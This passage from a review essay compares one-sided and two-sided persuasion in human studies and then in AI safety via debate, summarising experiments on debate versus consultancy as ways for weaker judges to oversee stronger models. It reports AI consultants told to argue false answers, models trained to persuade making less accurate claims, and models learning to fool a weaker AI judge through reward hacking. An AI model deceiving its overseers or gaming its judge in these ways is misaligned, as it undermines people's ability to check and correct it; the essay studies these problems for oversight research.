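People who thought about the first message more deliberately showed the opposite pattern. They held more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had read earlier. For example, if the first message moves them 10 points, they keep 9 of those, and the second message moves them back only 5, they end up 4 points on the first speaker's side. Careful thought, normally desirable in a judge, gave an advantage to whoever spoke first.

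Lumsdaine and Janis's 1953 experiment falls between these two patterns. Although the two speakers were heard a week apart, their effects cancelled out almost exactly for listeners whose first programme was one-sided, but not for those whose first programme was two-sided. Chong and Druckman's frames were essentially one-sided, so their results don't show how competition changes when one advocate has already raised the other's arguments.

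### Replying to a rival with more airtime

An advocate with little money may be able to reply only once to a rival's advertisement that people see many times. Cialdini, Lasky-Fink and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Parasite Counter*, tested a way to make the effect of that single reply last. The advocate copies the rival's advertisement closely and writes the reply over it. When people later see the original, the resemblance should remind them of the reply. The reply is the "poison", and it is parasitic because it relies on the rival's own advertisement to bring it to mind.

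In the first of seven experiments, 297 Americans saw advertisements for five invented politicians, including one called Walter McKinley. Everyone later saw the same counterclaims accusing McKinley of misleading voters, either written over a copy of his advertisement or in an unrelated design. At the end of the ten-minute survey, participants saw the original advertisement again and rated how likely they would be to vote for him. The reply written over his advertisement lowered the ratings by 0.61 standard deviations more than the reply in an unrelated design did. That is an *r* of about .3, nearly four times O'Keefe's average for refuting objections.

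In the second experiment, with 712 people, participants who rated McKinley straight after reading the reply gave the same ratings whichever version they had read. Among those who answered later, after seeing the original again, the embedded reply had an advantage of 0.63 standard deviations. Similarly, the better message had an advantage among McGuire's students and Lumsdaine and Janis's listeners only after they had heard from the other side again.

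These experiments also varied something close to sidedness. As Cialdini and colleagues acknowledge, the embedded replies repeated McKinley's claims and refuted them, whereas the ordinary replies gave the same refuting information without repeating the claims. Part of the embedded replies' advantage could therefore have come from presenting the claims and answers together, regardless of how the advertisement looked.

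The fourth experiment lasted 17 days. Participants saw McKinley's advertisement nine times, and all but a control group saw a reply once, on the third day. At first, the ordinary reply lowered willingness to vote for McKinley by 0.43 standard deviations compared with the control group, and the embedded reply lowered it by 1.18. By day 16 the ordinary reply had no detectable effect, but people who had seen the embedded reply were still 0.74 standard deviations less willing to vote for him than people who had seen the ordinary one.

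This is good evidence that an embedded reply lasts longer than an ordinary one. It is weaker evidence that repeating McKinley's advertisement weakens a reply, because every group saw the advertisement equally often. The ordinary reply might have faded just as fast if the advertisement had appeared only twice. About three in ten participants also dropped out after receiving a reply, though at similar rates in each group.

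Cialdini and colleagues then used real advertisements from the 2018 Democratic primary for governor of Michigan. Gretchen Whitmer was the leading candidate, and Shri Thanedar, one of Whitmer's main opponents, had published an attack advertisement. The 299 participants, none of them from Michigan, chose which of the two campaigns would receive ten cents. These are the shares who chose Whitmer:

| Reply that participants saw | Donated to Whitmer |
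|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Thanedar's real advertisement | 75% |
| Thanedar's claims written over Whitmer's advertisement | 60% |
| Both advertisements side by side | 58% |

Thanedar's real advertisement did not significantly change how honest Whitmer seemed to participants or how likely they said they were to vote for her. The researchers took this as a sign that merely providing counterarguments may not be enough. But the advertisement probably did have some effect on donations, which dropped 15 points, from 90% to 75%. With about 76 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for that drop is roughly 3 to 27 points. The advertisement may simply have introduced Thanedar to people who would otherwise have had no reason to pick an unknown candidate.

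The side-by-side version is the closest of these replies to a debate, because people saw both candidates' material at once. But in the experiment's scenario, Thanedar's campaign chose the comparison, with the headings "Typical Gretchen Whitmer ad" and "Here's what we say in our ad", and Whitmer had no chance to respond.

In a sixth experiment, the replies all handled the rival's claims the same way. They responded to a commercial that TurboTax, a tax software company, was about to show during the 2020 Super Bowl. The text of the reply stated that TurboTax had spent $10 million lobbying against free automatic tax filing. One group saw this text scroll over the Super Bowl commercial, another over a different TurboTax commercial, and a third on a black screen. The analysis covered 1,172 people who said they had watched the game.

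The day after the game, people who had seen the text over the Super Bowl commercial rated TurboTax 0.32 standard deviations lower than those who had seen it over the other commercial, and 0.21 lower than those who had seen it on a black screen. A week later the differences were 0.30 and 0.24. These effects are smaller than those for McKinley, perhaps because people already had opinions about TurboTax, but they are better evidence that the visual link itself matters.

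The memory results are harder to interpret. After the game, 74% of the first group could pick the reply out of a list, compared with 53% of those who had seen it over the other commercial, which fits the theory. But 76% of the black-screen group could also do it, and they still liked TurboTax better, so remembering the reply can't account for the whole effect. An embedded reply should help the argument come to mind during a commercial, which may be harder than recognising it on a list.

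All of these replies accused a rival of dishonesty, and Cialdini and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to honest rivals or to other kinds of communication, such as speeches and conversations. But if the explanation based on memory is right, a false accusation written over an honest advertisement might come to mind just as reliably as a true one.

### Listeners with strong convictions

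The 1949 rule recommends two-sided messages for people who disagree, but some people are much more attached to their views than others. A soldier who guesses that a war will end in 18 months may have little attachment to the guess, while someone who opposes abortion on moral grounds may hardly consider the other view.

Xu and Petty (2021), in *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for Morally Based Attitudes*, studied people whose attitudes had a strong moral basis. Young (2021), in *When people hold morally-based attitudes*, describes the experiments. The first two involved 375 Americans and covered gun control, on which the public is divided, and Nazis' freedom to speak in high schools, which most people oppose. Participants reported their attitudes and how far they based them on morality, then read a message arguing for the opposite position.

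For people who opposed letting Nazis speak in schools, the one-sided message gave strong arguments for allowing it. The two-sided message gave the same arguments but acknowledged that some people might find this "too much" for high school students. Everyone then rated how open they were to reconsidering their position. Among people who read the one-sided message, those with more strongly moral attitudes were less open, but this relationship disappeared among people who read the two-sided message.

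This finding concerns who benefits from a two-sided message, and it needn't mean that such messages do better on average. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale of openness, the one-sided message leaves people with weakly moral attitudes at 5 and people with strongly moral attitudes at 3, while the two-sided message leaves both groups at 4. Morality then no longer predicts openness among readers of the two-sided message, as Xu and Petty found, but if the groups are the same size, the average is 4 for both messages.

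The sample also leaves much uncertainty about the size of the difference. The 375 people were divided evenly among two topics and two messages, so at most about 94 read each message on each topic. On a single topic, the correlation between morality and openness would have to differ by about .29 between the two messages for the difference to be statistically significant. The same pattern appeared for both topics, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Young reports the direction of the effects but not their size.

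In a follow-up study, the message acknowledged only a weak opposing argument, for instance that gun ownership is bad because guns make upsetting loud noises. This version worked no better than a one-sided message, so merely including an opposing argument wasn't what helped. Readers apparently needed to see their own reasons treated with some respect, and someone who cares about deaths from shootings probably wouldn't see their reasons reflected in a complaint about noise.

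The message conceded a point about high school students without clearly answering it, so it looks nonrefutational. O'Keefe had found that nonrefutational messages on political and social subjects persuade slightly less than one-sided messages. Both results can hold because Xu and Petty mainly measured openness, and a person can become more willing to reconsider a view and still keep it.

In another study, participants didn't support a rule that people should always wear masks outside during the COVID-19 pandemic. A two-sided message made them more open to wearing masks than a one-sided message did, and they also said they would wear masks more often. A stated intention is a better sign of persuasion than openness alone, but it is still only an answer on a questionnaire, and people may answer more politely after a polite message.

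*Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* (Xu and Petty, 2024) extended the result to less moral topics. Its three studies, with 963 people, used other signs of a strong attitude, such as how sure people were of their views. Two-sided messages again made people with stronger attitudes more open to the opposing position. Morality may therefore matter mainly because moral attitudes tend to be strong.

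This could help explain why O'Keefe found that initial attitude wasn't a reliable moderator. O'Keefe compared audiences that favoured a conclusion with audiences that opposed it. Everyone in Xu and Petty's studies opposed the conclusion, but some opposed it more firmly than others. A reviewer who grouped casual and deep disagreement together would hide the difference Xu and Petty measured.

Greater openness also does not reliably make people's beliefs more accurate. It may help someone who is strongly convinced of a falsehood, but a respectful message can just as well weaken a true belief.

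### Trust and acceptance in vaccine messages

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities had to choose between messages that only reassured people about new vaccines and messages that also admitted their drawbacks. They needed both to persuade the public and to have its trust.

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) measured vaccine acceptance and trust separately in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*. Their preregistered experiments had more than 13,000 participants, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Participants read either vague information about a vaccine or an open account of its positive or negative features. Openness about negative features made people less willing to accept the vaccine, but it increased their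 trust in the health authorities and reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Vague information didn't increase acceptance, and it reduced trust.

This result matches Weston's 1967 prediction that mentioning an objection would reduce agreement but make the source look better. The gain in trust also fits attribution theory, since a health authority that wants people to take a vaccine has little reason except honesty to volunteer bad news. But in O'Keefe's review, nonrefutational messages outside advertising brought no reliable gain in credibility. Perhaps people saw the health authorities as having something to sell, as advertisers do. The comparison was also different, because Petersen and colleagues compared disclosure with vagueness, and a one-sided message can be quite specific.

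A persuasion researcher would count the drop in acceptance as a drawback, but it could also reflect sound judgement. If a vaccine has worse side effects than people assumed, some of them have a reason to hesitate. To tell good decisions from bad ones, researchers would need to know whether the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks for each participant, and whether the message led that person to the right conclusion.

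Openness doesn't always reduce acceptance. John Kerr and colleagues (2022) ran two randomised trials in the United Kingdom for *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*. The first took place in April 2021, before most adults under 50 could get a COVID-19 vaccine, according to The Communication Initiative. The researchers assigned 2,928 people to read one of three messages. The persuasive message, from the National Health Service's website, encouraged vaccination. The alternative approach set out risks as well as benefits, disclosed uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected likely misunderstandings in advance.

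Overall, people found the balanced message as trustworthy as the persuasive one. Those with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy, according to a summary from the Harvard School of Public Health. With nearly 1,000 people per message, the margin of error for a difference between two messages is about 0.09 standard deviations, so the trial could have detected a fairly small loss of trust. Willingness to get vaccinated didn't differ between the messages.

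In the second trial, on nuclear power, participants found the balanced message more trustworthy, but those who read the persuasive message were more likely to vote for new nuclear plants. This result counts against the discounting hypothesis, which assumes that readers agree less with an author they trust less.

The balanced messages in both trials differed from the persuasive ones in mentioning drawbacks, describing uncertainty, and correcting misunderstandings (a form of refutation). The trials are therefore useful evidence about a frank style of communication, but they can't show how much of its effect comes from including the other side.

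Trust could matter more in the long run than acceptance of one vaccine. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of that group, or roughly one in five of everyone surveyed, felt that important information was missing. The survey had no comparison group, and people can misjudge what changed their minds. Hesitant people may also blame official communication for doubts they already had.

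### Messages written by AI

No published experiment appears to have compared one-sided and two-sided versions of the same AI-written message, but two large studies are closely related. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect remained two months later.

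The model answered each person's own reasons, as a good refutational message tries to do for a whole audience. The control group talked to the model about an unrelated subject, so the experiment shows that the conversations worked, but not whether a model that ignored people's reasons and presented the case against the theory would have done worse.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. They varied the models' size, training and instructions, and whether the models tailored their arguments to the individual. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect on attitudes by up to 51%, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27%. They also fact-checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Where these methods made the models more persuasive,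 they also tended to make the claims less accurate.

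## AI debate against a single AI advisor, from 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. Like some of the training that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, debate rewards a model for persuading people, but it also gives the model an opponent that is rewarded for exposing its errors.

### The 2018 proposal

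People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have found themselves, but some answers contain flaws too subtle for them to notice. A second AI system could point out such a flaw, but it could also invent one, so the first system needs a chance to reply. Irving and colleagues turned this exchange into a game in which a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Because one system's win is the other's loss, neither has a reason to leave the other's mistakes unchallenged.

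"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison would cover many factors, such as beaches, prices and seasons, but the judge only has to decide whether Bob is right about the passport. If both systems always choose their best available reply, the outcome of this one line of argument shows how the others would have gone. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't tell which opening move is best, but can count the score after two experts have finished the game.

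Complexity theory makes the idea more exact. Suppose the judge is a fast computer program, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With two perfect debaters, such a judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes problems the program would take far too long to solve alone. For example, Alice might state how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in two, and so on. After about 40 divisions they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

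Irving and colleagues treat this as an analogy, because real debaters aren't perfect and people aren't programs. For human judges, the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained on many debates should give honest answers even without a debate.

The proposal also assumes that judges will understand the final point and decide it correctly. They must give up a false belief when the evidence goes against it, although people tend to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. They must also treat one exposed falsehood as decisive, even if another point by the same debater persuaded them. Irving and colleagues suggested using several judges, selecting the better ones or training them, but left the tests to later experimenters.

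"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with an image classifier as the judge. The classifier was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit and identified the digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels. The liar had to name its false digit in advance, and without that rule the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time. Neither debater could fake a pixel, so the judge always had some reliable evidence.

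### What to compare debate with

How good debate looks depends on what it is compared with. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case, and the obvious objection is that it handicaps the advisor by making it defend the wrong answer half the time. Suppose a model knows the answer to 84 of 100 questions. A judge who believes it will be right 84 times. If a coin toss decides which answer the model defends, the same judge will be right only about 50 times. Debate could easily do better than that and still be worse than asking the model and believing it. Zachary Kenton's team at Google DeepMind used consultancy in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and conceded that it is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

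The reply is that the 84% measures the model's knowledge, not the judge's ability to supervise it. A judge who always believes the model catches none of its 16 errors in every 100 answers, and would also miss deliberate deception. Consultancy shows whether a judge can tell a good case from a bad one without an opponent's help. But it doesn't show how well people would do with an advisor that usually tries to be right, so a fair assessment of debate needs other comparisons too.

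In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the advisor choose which answer to defend, and argued that this could work even with an AI that might be scheming, as long as its training rewards the most convincing answers and justifications. That depends on true answers being easier to defend convincingly than false ones. Akbir Khan, who was working on debate, doubted that non-experts could tell truth from lies this way. Khan could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who read only one of them might accept it, but in a debate the judge would compare the two.

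Under the 2018 proposal, debaters could also choose their own answers, even the same one. Experimenters usually assign opposite answers so that someone defends the wrong answer to every question. Most debate experiments therefore involve the same forced lying that critics object to in consultancy.

Debate can also be compared with a judge who answers alone. This is the most basic test, since a procedure that doesn't make judges more accurate hasn't helped them. The test is easier to pass when the judge knows less. Someone who has never seen a story can only guess at questions about it, so almost any quotation from the story will help, but a judge who can see a whole maths problem may already do well.

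### Experiments with hidden stories, 2022 to 2024

The early experiments mostly used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues published *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, and then tested debates with a second turn. People wrote the arguments for both answers, and the judges could also look at the text briefly. Neither version made the judges significantly more accurate.

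In 2023, Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. They hid the story from the judges completely, let the judges ask questions and decide when to stop, and recruited experienced debaters, including 12 students from New York University's debate team. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. The 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap is about 0 to 21 points, so the benefit could be large or negligible.

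When GPT-4 argued, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. With samples this small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 15 points in favour of consultancy to 11 in favour of debate.

The consultancies also show that judges can be less accurate with a more persuasive advisor. Judges believed dishonest human consultants 40% of the time. Their overall accuracy was 74%, so if honest and dishonest sessions were equally common, they believed honest consultants about 88% of the time. Judges believed GPT-4 13% of the time when it was dishonest and 74% of the time when it was honest. The human consultants therefore persuaded about 64% of judges and GPT-4 only about 44%, yet GPT-4's judges were right more often. GPT-4 was a safer advisor than a skilled human told to mislead because it was worse at lying.

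It was also a poor debater. More than a third of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Michael and colleagues concluded that debate might become useful as models got better at arguing. Their review of judges' mistakes partly supports this. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, a problem that should get worse with more skilful consultants. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater hadn't made good use of the evidence, which more skill should fix. But dishonest debaters would also become more skilful, so it remains uncertain whether judges would make fewer mistakes in debates overall.

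These judges had almost no initial opinions to overcome. In 91% of debates, they began within five points of even odds, unlike the judges in the studies by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro, Mester and colleagues (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026).

A year later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear advantage for debate over consultancy with AI debaters on the same kind of question. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Debates and consultancies had the same limit on total words.

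| Judges | Alone | With a consultant | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because the added persuasiveness helped consultants with the wrong answer most. The result for debaters is encouraging for debate as a training method, since choosing the more persuasive speech doesn't require knowing the right answer.

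AI judges score low with a consultant partly because they agree with it too often. They agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If the consultant is wrong in half the sessions, a judge that agrees 90% of the time can be at most 60% accurate, because even if it agrees with every honest consultant, it must also agree with 80% of the dishonest ones.

Two of the smaller experiments raise doubts about how much the arguing itself contributed. AI judges did best after one or two rounds of debate, and extra rounds didn't help. GPT-4 Turbo was also a more accurate judge when it saw only the debaters' quotations than when it saw their arguments too. The arguments apparently helped the side with the wrong answer. Much of the benefit may have come from having two opponents look for evidence.

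Kenton's team then tried nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic, science and pictures, with AI models as judges. Debate did better than assigned consultancy on all nine. When the question depended on a hidden text, most judges did better with a debate than when they answered alone. When judges and debaters had the same information, the benefit was small or absent, and a judge as capable as the debaters did worse with a debate than without one. Judges who could read the hidden text did best. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

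The team also tested Roger's alternative, using only the sessions where the consultant happened to defend the answer it would have chosen. Those answers were right 88% of the time for questions with a hidden text, 84% for questions without one and 71% for questions with pictures. Judges tended to agree with the consultant whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones. For questions with a hidden text, judges were more accurate overall with the lone consultant. For the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well either way, and the weaker judges did better with the consultant.

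An invented example shows why someone might still prefer the debate. Suppose the model is right on 84 of 100 questions. A judge who accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong, will judge about 77 correctly but approve about 14 of the 16 errors. If the judge instead hears an opponent too, and accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, the judge will be correct about 75 times and approve only 8 errors. A person who wants one answer is better off with the lone advisor, but a developer who will train the next model on whatever the judge approves may accept accuracy two points lower in order to approve fewer errors.

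### Hearing both sides without replies

A debate differs from a consultancy in at least two ways: the judge hears a case for each answer, and each side can respond to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael, best separates the effects of these two differences. It again used hidden stories from QuALITY, with 433 questions and two speeches per debater or consultant. The speakers were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a small model even in 2024.

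The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, initially agreed with consultants 72% of the time, so the researchers trained it on human verdicts until its confidence roughly matched its accuracy. This partly corrected the excessive agreement with consultants that had made consultancy look so bad in earlier work.

The researchers then added two versions of consultancy in which the judge reads a case for each answer. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads the two cases in separate sessions and the researchers average its verdicts. Suppose the judge gives answer A an 80% chance after reading the case for A, and gives B a 70% chance after reading the case for B. The judge has believed both consultants, so one verdict must be wrong. But a 70% chance for B is a 30% chance for A, so the average for A is (80 + 30)/2, or 55%, and the combined verdict is A. The combined verdict can therefore be right even if the judge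 is too trusting, as long as it finds the true case more convincing. In the other version, double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together.

The two consultants never reply to each other, but they are instructed to criticise the opposing answer. So they can attack it in advance, much as the author of a refutational message answers expected objections.

| What the judge reads | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
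|---|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultants, separately | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Two consultants, together | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| A debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat the single consultant by 9 percentage points. Having a case for each answer accounts for 4 of those points, and reading the cases side by side accounts for another 3. That leaves 2 points, about nine of the 433 questions, for everything else that distinguishes a debate, including the replies.

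Even those 2 points may have nothing to do with replies, because the debaters and consultants were trained differently. The debaters had practised against an opponent, while all the consultants, including those in double consultancy, had practised without one. Arnesen, Rein and Michael tested this with one-turn debates, in which neither debater can reply, and judges were as accurate as with two turns. A one-turn debate looks the same to the judge as a one-turn double consultancy, but in the second half of training, judges were more accurate with the debaters' speeches than with the consultants'. Practising against an opponent seems to have improved the opening speeches.

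During training, debaters came to quote 96% more words from the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' progress carried over almost perfectly to a different judge, GPT-4o. The consultants' progress carried over much less well, apparently because they had learned what worked on one particular judge. Training raised the accuracy of debate judges by 4 points and had no clear effect on the accuracy of consultancy judges.

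Refutation may still help in some cases, since these small models could simply have been bad at it. In a debate about why a family in one of the stories is travelling, each side replies mainly by accusing the other of misinterpreting a quotation and then restating its own case. A judge who can't read the story can't tell which accusation is fair. Replies may also help on harder questions, which are those that the model itself got wrong before it had practised debating. In the table, the advantage of debate over double consultancy was 3.7 points on these questions and 0.3 on easier ones, though better training could also explain that difference.

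The results from 2022 to 2024 come from outdated models, since current debaters are far more capable than GPT-4 or a small Llama. But later work would still have to explain why extra rounds did little or nothing to help debate judges in the studies by Khan, Kenton and Arnesen and their colleagues.

### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested much newer models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. They let the judge see the whole problem and did not make anyone defend an assigned answer, which avoided the two features that had drawn the most objections. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debates, another copy of the same model acted as a critic and said whether it agreed and why. They compared debate with open consultancy, where the proposer argued alone.

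They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right solutions and identifying wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
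|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain depends on the wording of the judge's instructions, and the last two are indistinguishable from zero. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less once the critic had spoken and tended to summarise what it had said instead.

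Elasky and colleagues concluded that both conditions have to hold. Five pairs are too few to establish that, particularly as the two conditions were always both present or both absent. Either condition alone might explain the pattern, and so might the models' general ability, since debate helped the more capable pairs. Their explanation is still plausible, because a critic with no more knowledge than the judge can't give it much new information. It could also account for some of the disappointing results in 2024, when judges often had the same information as the debaters.

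Where debate helped, most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Removing all the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. This resembles the earlier finding about extra rounds, but Arnesen's debaters opened without seeing each other's arguments, whereas this critic had already read the proposed solution. Its opening statement was therefore a response, and could include an input that made the program fail. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap with debate.

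All of these gains concern verdicts on finished answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) also tested debate as a way to train a model on maths problems. The model learned to fool a weaker AI judge more slowly when trained through debate than when trained without a critic, provided the critic's statements had a length limit.

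## The same comparison when judges already hold a view

People checking an AI system's answer about vaccines usually already have an opinion, unlike judges asked about a story they have never seen, and they may keep it whatever the arguments. Two teams have compared debate with consultancy among people who had already chosen an answer. Rahman and colleagues used claims about COVID-19, and Carro and colleagues used little-known developments in science and technology. In both experiments, judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, which is similar to the gap Khan and colleagues found among judges who could not see the story. It is less clear how much of the gap in these two experiments was caused by debate itself.

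### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and chose 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

The judges assessed claims related to the survey questions, and about half of the claims were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks, and another was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients. A sceptical outlook makes only some of these claims easier to get wrong. For example, a person who thinks masks are nearly useless can still agree that cloth ones are worse. The labels "mainstream" and "sceptical" describe a judge's general outlook, so a sceptic could start with the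 right answer to a particular claim.

GPT-4o played every consultant and debater. The researchers gave it web pages to cite, some accurate and some misleading, and told it that winning mattered more than complete honesty. Judges wrote a reply after each round, and a session took about 11 minutes. Each judge assessed several claims, for a total of 448 consultancies and 448 debates.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
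|---|---|---|
| Right before the arguments | 61.4% | 63.2% |
| Right after the arguments | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Brier score before | 0.266 | 0.272 |
| Brier score after | 0.335 | 0.231 |

Judges gave about 31 more right answers after the debates than before them, and about 6 fewer after the consultancies. Debate also reduced harmful reversals, in which a judge switches from the right answer to the wrong one.

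The Brier score is the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges started out slightly worse than 0.25, and debate made them slightly better than 0.25. Consultancy made them much worse. After hearing a consultant, they scored about 0.33, the same as a person who is 90% sure every time but right only 60% of the time. They were especially overconfident when they reported high confidence.

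If all the sessions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap in final accuracy would run from about 4 to 16 points. But each judge contributed six to nine sessions on average, and someone who is careless about one claim is probably careless about the next. Allowing for moderate correlation between a judge's sessions widens the interval to perhaps 2 to 18 points, so chance is still an unlikely explanation for the gap.

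The choice of debate judges is a bigger concern. All 68 people judged consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a more careful and more practised group. They probably didn't know much more about COVID-19, since the two initial accuracies differ by less than 2 points, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. If selection and practice together added 4 points, the real advantage of debate would be about 6. Comparing the 51 people's debates with their own earlier consultancies would remove the effect of selection, but not of practice.

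The arguments also differed between the two procedures. Two AI models classified the persuasion strategies, and both detected the use of conflicting evidence in about 67% of the debates, compared with 43% to 56% of the consultancies. They found accusations of inconsistency or faulty logic in 7% to 8% of the debates and at most 3% of the consultancies. The debaters seem to have competed mainly by producing evidence and seldom by attacking each other's reasoning. Emotional appeals and personal stories were rare in both procedures.

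### Why mainstream judges seemed to benefit more

Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 points among sceptics. The second figure is not statistically significant. A reader could easily conclude that debate does little for people with mistaken beliefs, but both figures compare debate with consultancy, not with what the judges thought beforehand. The published statistics imply roughly these final accuracies:

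| Judges | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 56% | 71% |
| Sceptical | 64% | 69% |

Debate improved both groups' answers by nearly the same amount, and the groups finished only about 2 points apart. They differed mainly after consultancy, when mainstream judges did noticeably worse than sceptics. Perhaps people with mainstream views are more willing to trust an advisor that cites sources, even when the advisor is wrong.

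The pattern could also be chance. The difference between the two advantages is about 10 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to 23. Rahman and colleagues tested whether a judge's outlook changed the effect of debate and got a *p* value of .13, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 13% of the time. They suggest that debate may help mainstream judges in particular by exposing them to competing evidence. A safer conclusion is that debate helped both groups, and that nobody yet knows whether consultancy harms one group more.

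A revised version of the paper adds human judgments of claims about climate change and reports an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The 10-point figure is for the COVID-19 claims, so the advantage on climate was apparently closer to 4.

### Unfamiliar science, with one session per person

Carro and colleagues wanted judges who had a hunch about the answer but no expertise. They chose ten developments that most people haven't followed closely, such as controlled nuclear fusion and the 3D printing of human organs, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. One pair is about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned these flights, which held back an existing market. The false statement is that the United States paid for exploratory research and then lost interest because the idea wasn't viable.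 People who think nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to pick the false one.

Participants first answered the general question, here whether such aircraft exist. Carro and colleagues called those who got it right "grounded" and those who got it wrong "erroneous". Participants then picked one of the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After three rounds of debate or consultancy, in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued in turns of up to 100 words, they chose between the statements again.

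The advisors had no sources to cite and had to stay consistent with the general belief behind their statement. The debater with the false statement about supersonic flight therefore had to deny that working supersonic airliners existed. In a sample debate, one side says Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, and the other argues that a country can't ban something that doesn't exist. A reader who has never heard of Concorde has to work out which debater is making things up.

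The experiment had 507 participants in five conditions, and each person took part in only one session. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = .028). In the consultancy condition, it went from 51.25% to 48.75%, indistinguishable from no change.

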